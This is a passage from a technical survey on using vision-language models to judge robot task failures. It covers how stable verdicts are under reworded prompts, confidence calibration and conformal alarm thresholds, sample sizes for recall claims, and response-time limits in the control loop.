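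The paper reports two measures. The flip rate is the share of rewordings that change the original instruction's verdict from failure to success or the reverse. The crossing rate is the share of recordings judged a success under at least one rewording and a failure under at least one other.

| Judge | Flip rate, synonyms | Flip rate, action or goal | Crossing rate, synonyms | Crossing rate, action or goal |
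|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.6% | 13.6% | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 11.4% |

The "action or goal" columns cover rewordings that turn a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. These usually flipped the verdict more often than synonyms did. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least stable model on such rewordings, giving contradictory verdicts on 60.7% of recordings. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably improved stability.

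The flips seem to concentrate on certain recordings. Each recording has about nine rewordings, so if GPT-5.1's 10.1% flip rate applied independently to each one, about 62% of recordings would have at least one flip. The actual share, the crossing rate, is only 30%. A user can therefore ask the question in several ways and send the recordings with conflicting verdicts to a person.

RoboReward-8B is the most stable judge in the table and had the smallest error in its progress scores. But its developers also built the collection these recordings come from, which gives it an advantage. On the FailBench source that contains only failures, it labelled all 30 as successes. A judge that is stable when the question is reworded may therefore still miss failures on another robot.

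There is much less evidence about other changes to the question. Jeung and colleagues reworded the goal, but didn't compare "did the robot succeed?" with "did the robot fail?" or reverse the order of the permitted answers. Both changes are worth testing, because asking about failure might weaken Gemma's bias towards success, and reordering the answers would show whether a judge favours an answer because of its position.

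Research on judges of written text suggests that wording effects are common. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials of each. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both prompts for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and found that rewording reduced agreement on all four of its tasks, even after accounting for how often each judge's verdicts varied without rewording. Agreement fell most when the judge gave a rating on an ordered scale.

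### Measuring the flip rate

A judge sometimes changes its verdict when the same question is repeated with the same input. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) repeated questions about clips in which a robot was losing progress. Among the clips that each judge had answered correctly with the frames in both forward and reverse order, the repeat changed 6 of 95 verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 5 of 74 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 5 of 91 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini and Qwen ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make answers repeatable. Text placed beside the frames can also change verdicts, so a tester should keep it fixed or leave it out.

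The cropping experiment shows why a repeat is needed. On the sources with both outcomes, cropping changed 383 of 2,136 verdicts (18%), but some of those verdicts might have changed anyway. Gemini 3 Flash's full-picture score on RH20T was 0.60 in the main evaluation and 0.655 in the later run with more repeatable settings, a larger difference than the gain from cropping on the same source.

The tester should start a flip test by fixing and recording the camera positions, the order and resolution of the views, any cropping, the exact prompt, the answer format and the model version. A person then tries to answer the question from the same pictures. If they can't, the setup needs a better camera view, and rewording the prompt won't solve the problem. If the views conflict, the prompt can require the judge to describe each one before giving a verdict, but this change also needs testing.

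Next, the tester runs the judge twice on the same recordings with identical input, then once with each harmless change. Suitable changes include a synonym, a rewritten goal, a different order of answers or views, and slightly different lighting. Moving the camera is harmless only if the deciding evidence stays visible. The useful figure is

excess flip rate = flip rate after the change − flip rate on an identical repeat.

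Suppose 12 of 200 verdicts flip on the repeat and 30 flip after a rewording. The excess flip rate is 15% − 6% = 9 percentage points. The 30 disagreements also give a minimum error rate without any labels. When two prompts give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one is wrong, so the two prompts made at least 30 errors in their 400 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 7.5%.

A judge with a low flip rate can still be unreliable. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts for merged and separate pictures, but it accepted only 6% of successful attempts in either format. They argue that a reliable judge's verdict should also change when the outcome changes. The tester should therefore include matched pairs, such as a peg that is fully seated and one that stops just short, and count how often the judge gets both right. The tester should also count flips from "failure"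 to "success" separately, because they turn a detected failure into a missed one.

If the tester compares several prompts or views, they should measure final accuracy on recordings that were not used to choose among them. After any later change to the camera, crop, prompt or model version, the tester has to repeat the flip test and measure failure recall, safe recall and warning times again, because the change can shift errors from one kind of failure to another without changing the average score.

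## Checking the model's confidence and setting an alarm threshold

Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence score lets the user trade missed failures against false alarms by choosing how high the score for "failure" must be before the robot stops. The user can also send doubtful cases to a person. Both uses require the score to be higher when a failure is more likely, and a tester has to check this on robot recordings.

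### Where a confidence score comes from

A VLM produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each possible token it computes a number called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, presents a specialist detector for finished attempts that uses only two tokens, "true" and "false":

P(success) = exp(z_true / T) / (exp(z_true / T) + exp(z_false / T))

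Here z_true and z_false are the two logits, and T is a constant that Chen fitted to validation recordings and set to 0.9. If z_true exceeds z_false by 2, the probability of success is 0.90. With T = 2, it would be 0.73, because a larger T makes the scores less extreme.

Some commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, but a user can ask for a number in the prompt instead. Chen did this with four general-purpose models. On 459 recordings from laboratories and robots that were not in RoboJev's robot training data, their stated numbers ranked successes above failures almost as well as RoboJev's token probabilities did. With a cut-off at 0.5, GPT-6.1 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, GPT-6 Astra 77.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%. RoboJev scored 78.2%, but it received ten frames per attempt while the other models received only four. The four general-purpose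 models are much newer than those in FailBench, yet their scores are close to FailBench's best, 0.77, which was measured on different recordings.

A user can also ask the same question ten times and count the answers. If eight of the ten are "failure", the failure score is 0.8. This costs ten times as much and only works if the answers can vary. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times at temperature 0. Accuracy hardly changed between runs, but both models made many mistakes, so agreement at that setting shows only that the judge is repeatable.

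### What calibration measures

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

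ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total, acc_m is the share of correct verdicts in the bin and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose 600 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 400 have an average confidence of 0.75 and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A judge can have a very low ECE and still be useless for detecting failures. In the navigation recordings of Farooq and colleagues, 4.06% of the frames are unsafe. Suppose a judge answers "not unsafe" for every frame with 96% confidence, regardless of the image. Its failure recall is zero, but its ECE is only 0.0006, because all its verdicts fall into one bin with 95.94% accuracy and 96% confidence.

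This judge ignores the pictures and gives every frame the same failure score, so it cannot rank failures above non-failures. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting as half. Every comparison is a tie for this judge, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

A judge can also rank cases perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it gives every failure a score of 0.3 and every non-failure a score of 0.2, an alarm at 0.25 would make no errors. Good ranking is therefore more valuable than good calibration for setting an alarm, because the user can move the threshold but can't separate cases that have the same score. Calibration becomes important when someone treats the score as a probability, for example by stopping the robot whenever the probability of failure exceeds 5%.

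Chen's results show how both change on unfamiliar robots.

| Recordings | Number | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot type used in training, new sessions | 268 | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| Community videos with a clear outcome | 135 | 0.984 | 0.027 |
| Laboratories and robots not in the robot training data | 459 | 0.890 | 0.148 |

On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev often underestimated the probability of success, so a user with a fixed threshold would get extra false alarms. Changing T can't correct this, because T moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. A correction that also shifts the scores needs labelled recordings from the new robot, and Chen recommends using such recordings to choose the threshold.

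The ECE of 0.027 on the community videos is also less reassuring than it looks, because it excludes the 65 of 200 videos that Chen's annotator marked as ambiguous. A user would most want the model's confidence to be low on those videos.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found miscalibration in robot policies' estimates of their own success. It proposes two remedies: combining the results from several prompts, and Platt scaling, which refits the scores with a slope and an offset. Both could be applied to a separate judge, but the study concerns the policies themselves.

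### Confidence on robot recordings

Saurabh and colleagues tested confidence directly on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes. The accuracy and failure recall in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report for successes.

| Judge | Task | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Move near an object | 0.979 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | Pick up | 0.987 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
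| GPT-4.1 | Put in | 0.994 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | Put on | 0.987 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Move near an object | 0.9999 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pick up | 1.0000 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put in | 1.0000 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Put on | 1.0000 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so Gemini's ECE on the first task is at least 0.42. Its confidence is also nearly useless for finding its mistakes. Saurabh and colleagues compared each model's uncertainty with the size of its errors in judging both the success and the quality of an attempt. The rank correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 for Gemini and from −0.02 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1, where 1 would mean that larger errors always came with greater uncertainty. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

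Farooq and colleagues tested the three small models from their early-warning study. Their prompt allows three answers, so they used several measures of confidence. Two were the highest probability and the gap between the top two probabilities. For example, if the three probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, these measures are 0.70 and 0.45. Two others measured how evenly the probability is spread across the answers. They correlated each measure with correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The table shows the correlations for the highest probability.

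| Judge | Input | 4 frames | 24 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Pictures | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Qwen | Pictures and sensors | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA | Pictures | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA | Pictures and sensors | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| InternVL | Pictures | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| InternVL | Pictures and sensors | 0.02 | −0.13 | 0.09 |

A correlation of about 0.3 is useful but weak. If the confidence scores followed a bell curve, Qwen would give a right answer a higher score than a wrong one about 70% of the time. The correlation is also a poor guide to Qwen's confidence on unsafe frames, which matter most. With 32 pictures and no sensor readings, Qwen got every unsafe frame wrong, but these made up only about 15% of its errors, so the overall correlation could be positive even if Qwen were highly confident on all of them.

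The correlation between InternVL's confidence and its correctness falls to −0.52 with 30 pictures, so the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong. A rule that sent its least confident answers to a person would mostly send correct ones. Sending the most confident answers instead wouldn't be safe either, because the sign of the correlation depends on the input. With sensor readings, it is slightly positive for 2 and 4 frames, negative for 6 to 24 and positive again from 26. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the data contain far fewer than 34,912 independent cases. The small correlations may therefore be due to chance, though this is less likely for the values near −0.5.

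Farooq and colleagues also compared the models' calibration. With pictures alone, Qwen had a significantly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than both other models at 13 of the 16 history lengths. With sensor readings, it did not have a significantly lower ECE than both at any length. These comparisons are relative, so they don't show whether any of the models is calibrated well enough to use.

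### Handing doubtful cases to a person

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Failure Detection in Robotic Manipulation* (Chowdhury and Au, 2026) tests six models on recordings of real robots. It proposes that the VLM assess whether it can complete the task and, if not, pause and hand over to a human operator. It concludes that well-calibrated VLMs can be trusted to ask for help when needed.

The conclusion depends on the judge being "well-calibrated". Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash handed a person every video on which its confidence was below 90%. On the first task in the table above, its mean confidence of 0.9999 implies that fewer than one answer in 500 could fall below that threshold. The person would see almost none of the videos and would miss nearly all the wrong verdicts, which make up about 42% of all verdicts. The judge that answers "not unsafe" with 96% confidence would never hand over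 a video, despite its near-perfect ECE.

A tester should therefore measure how many cases the rule hands to a person and how many failures the judge still misses among the rest. In a test of 1,000 attempts with 20 failures, for example, the judge alone might miss 12. If the rule hands over 100 attempts that include 8 of those 12, a person reviews a tenth of the attempts and 4 failures get through. Choosing 100 attempts at random would catch only about one of the 12. Comparing the rule with random selection shows whether the confidence score helps.

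### Setting a threshold for a chosen miss rate

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold from labelled examples without assuming that the scores are probabilities. The scores only have to rank the cases. To limit missed failures, the tester applies it to recordings of failures:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, for example 5%.
2. Collect failures that were not used to train the judge or choose its prompt, for example 99 of them.
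3. Run the judge and record one failure score for each failure. If a failure lasts for many frames, use the highest score in that period.
4. Multiply the miss rate by the number of failures plus one, and round down. Here 0.05 × 100 = 5.
5. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the fifth. If it is 0.12, raise an alarm whenever the score is 0.12 or more.

The method works because a new failure is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Adding it brings the total to 100 scores, and the robot misses it only if its score is among the five lowest. The chance of that is at most 5 in 100. With fewer than 19 calibration failures, step 4 gives zero, and only a threshold that always raises an alarm meets a 5% target. A 1% target needs at least 99 calibration failures.

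The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 failures the tester might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5% should use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, which will cause more false alarms.

This procedure does not limit false alarms, which depend on how well the judge ranks failures above harmless frames. The judge that ignores the pictures gives every frame a failure score of 0.04, so the threshold is also 0.04 and every frame sets off the alarm. This meets the target for missed failures, but the false-alarm rate is 100%. A similar problem affects any judge that answers only yes or no. In the test by Tabbara and colleagues, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 answered "not failure" for 109 of the 250 failures. It gave no score to separate those failures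 from harmless frames, so meeting any missed-failure target below about 43% would require an alarm on every frame. The tester therefore also has to apply the threshold to recordings without failures and count the false alarms per hour.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee assumes that the new failure and the calibration failures are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 scores is equally likely. Frames from the same recording usually break this assumption, so the procedure uses one score per failure. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out the broader problem that a robot's observations form a time series whose distribution can change as the robot works.

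Even a change in the mix of failures can raise the miss rate. Suppose that 95 of the 99 calibration failures are toppled bottles with high scores and the other four are hidden contacts with very low scores. The alarm threshold, set at the fifth-lowest score, is then the lowest score for a toppled bottle. The judge will miss about 5% of new failures if the mix stays the same. But if the robot moves to a crowded table where 30% of failures are hidden contacts, it will miss about 31%, although its performance on each kind of failure hasn't changed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on this increase that depends on how far the distribution of errors has moved. Here, the share of hidden contacts rises by 26 points, so the miss rate can rise by at most about 26 points.

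Most experiments on such changes test detectors that use signals from the robot's policy, not VLM judges. Navasardyan and colleagues observe that most of these detectors calibrate their thresholds only on successful attempts. This avoids the need to collect failures, but the guarantee then limits false alarms and not missed failures.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of this kind, called FAIL-Detect. It scores how unusual the robot's observations or planned actions are, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies during the attempt. If conditions stay the same, the share of successful attempts with a false alarm should not exceed the chosen level. In simulation, the thresholds still worked after the researchers moved the camera 10 cm partway through an attempt.

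The thresholds did not carry over as well on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to fold a towel that started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds from the original conditions, most versions of the detector did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful attempt as a failure. Xu and colleagues argue that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to deserve an alarm. Thresholds calibrated on successes in the new conditions gave better results, but someone has to collect those successes first. Each real-robot test also had only 50 attempts.

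In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for the changes. They start with SAFE, the detector that learns from a policy's internal features, and add attempts with distracting objects or reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They then test it under further changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table shows F1 scores for detecting failures, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. π0-FAST is a variant of the π0 policy.

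| Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always answering "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, but on the real robot with π0, both score lower than a program that always answers "failure". F1 doesn't count correctly recognised successes, so this program scores well when most attempts fail. Even so, at the setting meant to limit false alarms to 10%, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, which implies that it caught only about a tenth of the failures. SAFECAST's F1 was 0.30, which implies that it caught about a fifth.

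The small amount of data may be part of the difficulty. For π0 on the real robot, the original calibration set had 14 successful attempts, and the altered conditions added nine. More variety didn't always help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all the visual and language changes they had devised, including different lighting and table textures, the detector generally did worse than with distracting objects and rewordings alone. They acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change.

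A user can notice some changes by tracking the judge's scores. If the alarm rate on ordinary work rises from 2% to 10% after someone moves a lamp, the old threshold probably no longer applies. Missed failures are harder to notice because they produce no alarm, so a person also has to review a random sample of the recordings that the judge passed.

### How many failures a claim needs

Once the threshold is fixed, the tester should check it on failures that played no part in choosing it. For a failure recall r measured on n independent failures, the 95% margin of error is roughly

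1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

For Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which caught 141 of 250 failures (r = 0.564), the margin is about 6 points either way.

The formula fails when the judge misses nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead calculate how likely a perfect result would be if the judge weren't good enough. A judge that misses 1% of failures has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. This chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 independent failures without a miss. With one miss, it takes 473 failures.

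| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A robot that fails in 5% of its attempts would need nearly 6,000 attempts to produce 299 failures. Staging failures is faster, but the result then applies only to staged failures.

Counting frames instead of failures makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose 250 failure frames come from 50 failures, with five frames each, and verdicts on frames of the same failure have a correlation of 0.8. The frames then carry about as much information as 250 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 60 independent frames. A recall of 0.564 would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way instead of 6.

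Tests on real robots are usually much smaller than this. Navasardyan and colleagues note that researchers typically compare policies on 20 to 30 real attempts, too few to tell them apart with statistical confidence. Even if all 30 attempts were failures and the judge caught every one, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

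## Response time and the judge's place in the control loop

A slow judge can be right about a picture and still answer too late to help. Suppose the robot from the early-warning example drives at 1 m/s and its VLM takes two seconds to judge a picture. The robot moves two metres before the answer arrives. If the answer is "unsafe", the robot needs another half-second to react and two seconds to brake, and it covers 1.5 metres more in that time. It can therefore stop only for hazards that were at least 3.5 metres away when the picture was taken.

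The delay can double if the judge handles one picture at a time. A child who steps out just after the camera takes a picture first appears in the next one, two seconds later, and the judge needs two more seconds to answer. By the time the judge raises the alarm, the robot has moved four metres since the child stepped out. Sending a picture every half-second, without waiting for earlier answers, would cut this to 2.5 metres, but four queries would have to run at once.

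### Measured response times

A robot that updates its commands 20 times a second, like those in Tabbara and colleagues' simulations, has 50 milliseconds per control step. At 10 updates a second, it has 100 milliseconds.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several failure monitors on a data-centre GPU. The other measurements in the table come from two older studies. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives timings for the language models that monitored a small drone. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives timings for GPT-4o's answers to questions about robot videos.

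| Model | Input | Hardware | Mean time | Control steps at 20 per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP's detector, a small network | Current pictures | A800 GPU | 9.7 ms | 0.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| MPNet, a small language model | Text | Jetson AGX Orin | 28 ms | 0.6 | Sinha and colleagues |
| RoboMeter, a VLM that scores progress | 8 frames | A800 GPU | 109 ms | 2.2 | Liu and colleagues |
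| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with written reasoning | Text | Cloud | 3.1 s | 62 | Sinha and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | Video | Cloud | 14.0 s | 280 | Agia and colleagues |
| GPT-4, with written reasoning | Text | Cloud | 18.9 s | 378 | Sinha and colleagues |

Only the two smallest models answer within one control step. The cloud measurements date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how long a current model would take. The means also don't show how long the slowest answers take. GPT-4's times had a standard deviation of 3.9 seconds, so if they followed a bell curve, about one answer in 29 would take longer than 26 seconds.

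### Asking the VLM inside the loop

In the simplest arrangement, a program sends pictures to the VLM at regular intervals and stops the robot if the answer is "failure". Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B this way, querying it at every step. Liu and colleagues queried RoboMeter at every fourth frame, which at 20 frames a second would be once every 200 milliseconds. Each answer would arrive before the next query, but a failure could still be visible for about 0.3 seconds before the alarm, even if RoboMeter recognised it in the first picture it received showing the failure.

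While a robot waits for a slow judge, it can either hold its position and its last gripper command until the answer arrives or continue with the actions it has already planned. *VLALagBench* (2026) simulates slow policies in the same two ways.

If the robot holds still while it waits for the judge, the images being judged still match the scene as long as nothing else moves, but the task takes longer. If a robot waits two seconds before every group of ten actions, a task that normally takes 20 seconds takes 100. Holding still may also be unsafe, for example if a person is walking into the arm's path or the gripper is holding a cup at an angle. Continuing to move avoids the pauses, but the robot may have knocked over a bottle by the time the judge answers.

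*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts a vision-language model inside the loop of a real safety filter. The model, OWLv2, draws boxes around objects that match a description instead of answering in text. For example, when a user tells the robot to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape, OWLv2 finds the area in the camera image, and the program uses depth measurements to place it on the floor plan and add it to the failure set. The program then recalculates the safety value function, starting from the previous solution to save time.

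The robot doesn't stop while this happens, but keeps using the last completed filter, which intervenes slightly before the value reaches zero to allow for delays in the network and in carrying out actions. The real robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s. This arrangement works well for rugs and caution tape, which stay where a second-old picture shows them, but less well for people, who move.

Extra time does not correct a wrong box. In a simulated home gym, the instruction to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one about four times too large. If the model misses a hazard, the failure set does not include it.

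*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) avoids the delay by removing the VLM from the loop. Its filter identifies the target object from the policy's attention (a measure of which parts of the picture influence the policy's actions). A lightweight tracker then follows the target and the obstacles, so the filter can run at every control step. The tests include an obstacle that moves adversarially during the attempt. This approach suits collision avoidance, but it has no obvious way to apply a rule about spilled water.

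### A fast detector with a slow VLM

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that a monitor may still be diagnosing a problem when the collision it should prevent occurs. Two systems from 2024 address this by using a fast detector for urgent work and a large model for slower reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues' drone monitor first stores numerical summaries of ordinary scenes. During flight, MPNet produces a numerical summary from a text description of the current scene, and the monitor compares this summary with the stored ones. An unusual scene triggers a large language model, which decides whether the drone should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing somewhere else.

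The planner has to keep the fallbacks reachable until the answer arrives. It therefore plans a route to each one and makes all the routes share the same first part, which lasts as long as the slowest expected answer takes. The drone can follow this shared part whichever fallback it turns out to need, and it usually slows down as it does so.

Sinha and colleagues tested this in 500 simulated scenarios, allowing up to 1.5 seconds for an answer. The drone reached the chosen fallback every time, compared with 23% of cases with a planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay, and 15% with one that started planning only after detecting the danger.

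The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within the allowed time. The 1.5 seconds matched another study's figure for short, conversational prompts to GPT-4, but in the paper's own measurements GPT-4 averaged 18.9 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning. A drone can wait that long only if it has somewhere safe to stay, such as the zone where the paper's real drone could hover. The large model also judges the scene that set off the alarm, so its answer doesn't reflect anything that changes during the wait. And the large model is never queried if the fast detector finds nothing unusual, as may happen when a robot arm is about to hit a wine bottle that has stood beside it all week.

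Sentinel, Agia and colleagues' system, runs a fast check and a slow check in parallel and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. The fast check, called STAC, measures how inconsistent the policy's successive plans are. The slow check gives a VLM the video so far, the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing to make progress. The time limit helps the VLM distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one. Agia and colleagues argue that a 14-second response time is acceptable for the slow check because a robot that has stalled or drifted away from its task rarely needs urgent intervention.

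The two checks catch different failures. In simulated tests where most failures involved a lack of progress, STAC alone caught 44% and Sentinel caught 93%, though Sentinel's false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. In 20 attempts to push a real chair, ten of which failed, STAC caught eight, GPT-4o caught nine, and Sentinel caught all ten and raised one false alarm.

In the chair test, GPT-4o's average detection time, 12.9 seconds into the attempt, was shorter than its average response time of 14.0 seconds. The published detection times therefore probably leave out the wait for the answer. If so, the alarm would reach a working robot about 27 seconds into the attempt.

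Sentinel is weakest when the policy fails both confidently and suddenly. Like VLA-FAIL, STAC can miss a collision with the bottle if the policy's plans agree with one another, and the VLM's answer comes long after the collision. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them.

The fast half may not be very fast either. When Liu and colleagues ran STAC with the policy π0.5, each check took 224 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the policy alone, because STAC has to sample many plans. VLA-FAIL avoids this extra sampling by comparing plans the policy has already made.

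Later systems do the slow reasoning before an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, which uses large models to choose fallback goals and anticipate possible failures while the robot is working normally. When a monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS only has to plan a path to one of those goals. It classified hazards more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted on the spot, but it still depends on the large models anticipating the right kinds of danger.

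*CheckVLA* (2026) uses a fast check to decide when to call a slow policy for a new plan. The policy takes a median of 286 milliseconds, or about three control steps at 10 steps per second, while the check usually takes less than one step. For the same number of policy calls, calling the policy when the check found a problem scored 3.9 points higher than calling it at regular intervals.

Running a monitor in parallel can remove the wait for its verdict, but the verdict is still based on old observations. The monitor in *VLA-Corrector* (2026) takes 27 milliseconds on average but delays the controller by only 0.008 milliseconds, because it computes while the robot is moving. It missed no deadline in 500 steps of 100 milliseconds each. Even so, the observation it judges is about 27 milliseconds old when the verdict arrives. A VLM that ran in parallel for two seconds might also add almost no waiting,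 but a robot moving at one metre per second would travel two metres before the verdict arrived.

### Labelling offline and running a small network

The VLM can also label recorded pictures before the robot starts. A developer then trains a small network on the labels, and only that network runs on the robot. ShieldVLA, which the next section covers, makes no VLM calls at run time.

The detector in *ReAP* gives an idea of how fast such a network can run, although its labels came from the final outcomes of attempts rather than from a VLM. Every frame of a successful attempt gets a target risk of 0. In a failed attempt, the target rises steadily from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last, because the early frames often look normal. An existing image model turns each picture into features, and the small network learns to predict the risk from them.

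Liu and colleagues compared this detector with RoboMeter after training both on the same attempts. On attempts by the policy OpenVLA, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.744 and RoboMeter's was 0.739. On attempts by π0, the scores were 0.838 and 0.831. The small network was about as accurate as the VLM and 11 times as fast.

The robot doesn't have to wait for a long answer while it moves. The remaining delay is about 10 milliseconds of computation plus the time the failure takes to become visible. Liu and colleagues shorten the wait for visible signs with another small network, which predicts the risk after the policy's next few actions and adds 14 milliseconds to each policy query. Looking ten steps ahead, or half a second at 20 steps per second, gave the best combined score for accuracy and early warning. Looking 20 or 30 steps ahead scored lower. In their real-robot tests, the alarms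 did not change what the robot did, so the results don't show how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

A VLM working offline can also use later frames, where a carton that has moved reveals an earlier contact, and a person can check doubtful labels. At 14 seconds per answer, labelling 10,000 frames sequentially would take about 39 hours, which is tolerable for a job that runs once.

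But the network learns the VLM's systematic mistakes along with its correct answers. Training can average out random errors, but if the VLM labels every hidden contact as safe, the network will learn that hidden contacts are safe. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar risk for a small policy trained to imitate a large one. The small policy runs about three times as fast, but it can silently inherit the large one's failures, including opening and closing the gripper needlessly.

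A small network may also do badly on unfamiliar tasks. When Liu and colleagues left three tasks out of the training data, their monitor's balanced accuracy on those tasks was only 0.677, even though they set the alarm thresholds using attempts at the same tasks. A network trained for fixed rules also needs new labels and more training when the user gives it a new rule, whereas the robot that Santos and colleagues tested can respond to a new instruction while it is running.

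### More frames, longer reasoning and a later answer

Extra frames are worth the time when the judge has to detect change over time. With a single image, GPT-4o reported a failure in every simulated box-closing attempt by Agia and colleagues, including the successful ones. With video, it correctly passed 91% of the successes and caught 77% of the failures. More frames helped much less with judging distance to people and obstacles. Farooq and colleagues found in their navigation tests that going from 2 pictures to 32 raised Qwen's accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points when it judged from pictures alone. They did not measure the added delay.

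Written reasoning involves a similar trade-off. In Sinha and colleagues' written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 65% of the dangerous anomalies when it answered directly and 89% when it reasoned first, but its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 10%. Pacaud and colleagues' detector, however, was equally accurate with and without reasoning.

A correct answer that arrives too late is still a missed failure, so the useful figure is

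timely recall = failure recall × share of failures that leave enough time for the answer.

If a direct answer arrives in time for 90% of failures and a reasoned answer for 50%, GPT-4's recalls give a timely recall of 0.65 × 0.90 = 0.585 for the direct answer and 0.89 × 0.50 = 0.445 for the reasoned one. Reasoning first would be better only if its answers arrived in time for at least 66% of failures. This calculation assumes the judge is equally good at recognising fast and slow failures.

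The answer format can save some time. Park and colleagues' prompt asks for a 0 or 1, followed by a short reason. If the model writes them in that order, a program can act on the number before the reason is complete. The reason then serves only as a record, because the model writes it after the verdict.

A tester should measure the delay from when the camera takes the picture to when the motors receive a different command, using the network connection that the robot will use in practice. The time limit for answers should be based on the slowest ones, not the average. The robot also needs a rule for answers that miss the limit, such as slowing down until the next one arrives. If 95% of answers arrive within the limit and the robot sends one query a second, it will have to apply that rule about three times a minute.

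## Turning judgments into a margin for a safety filter

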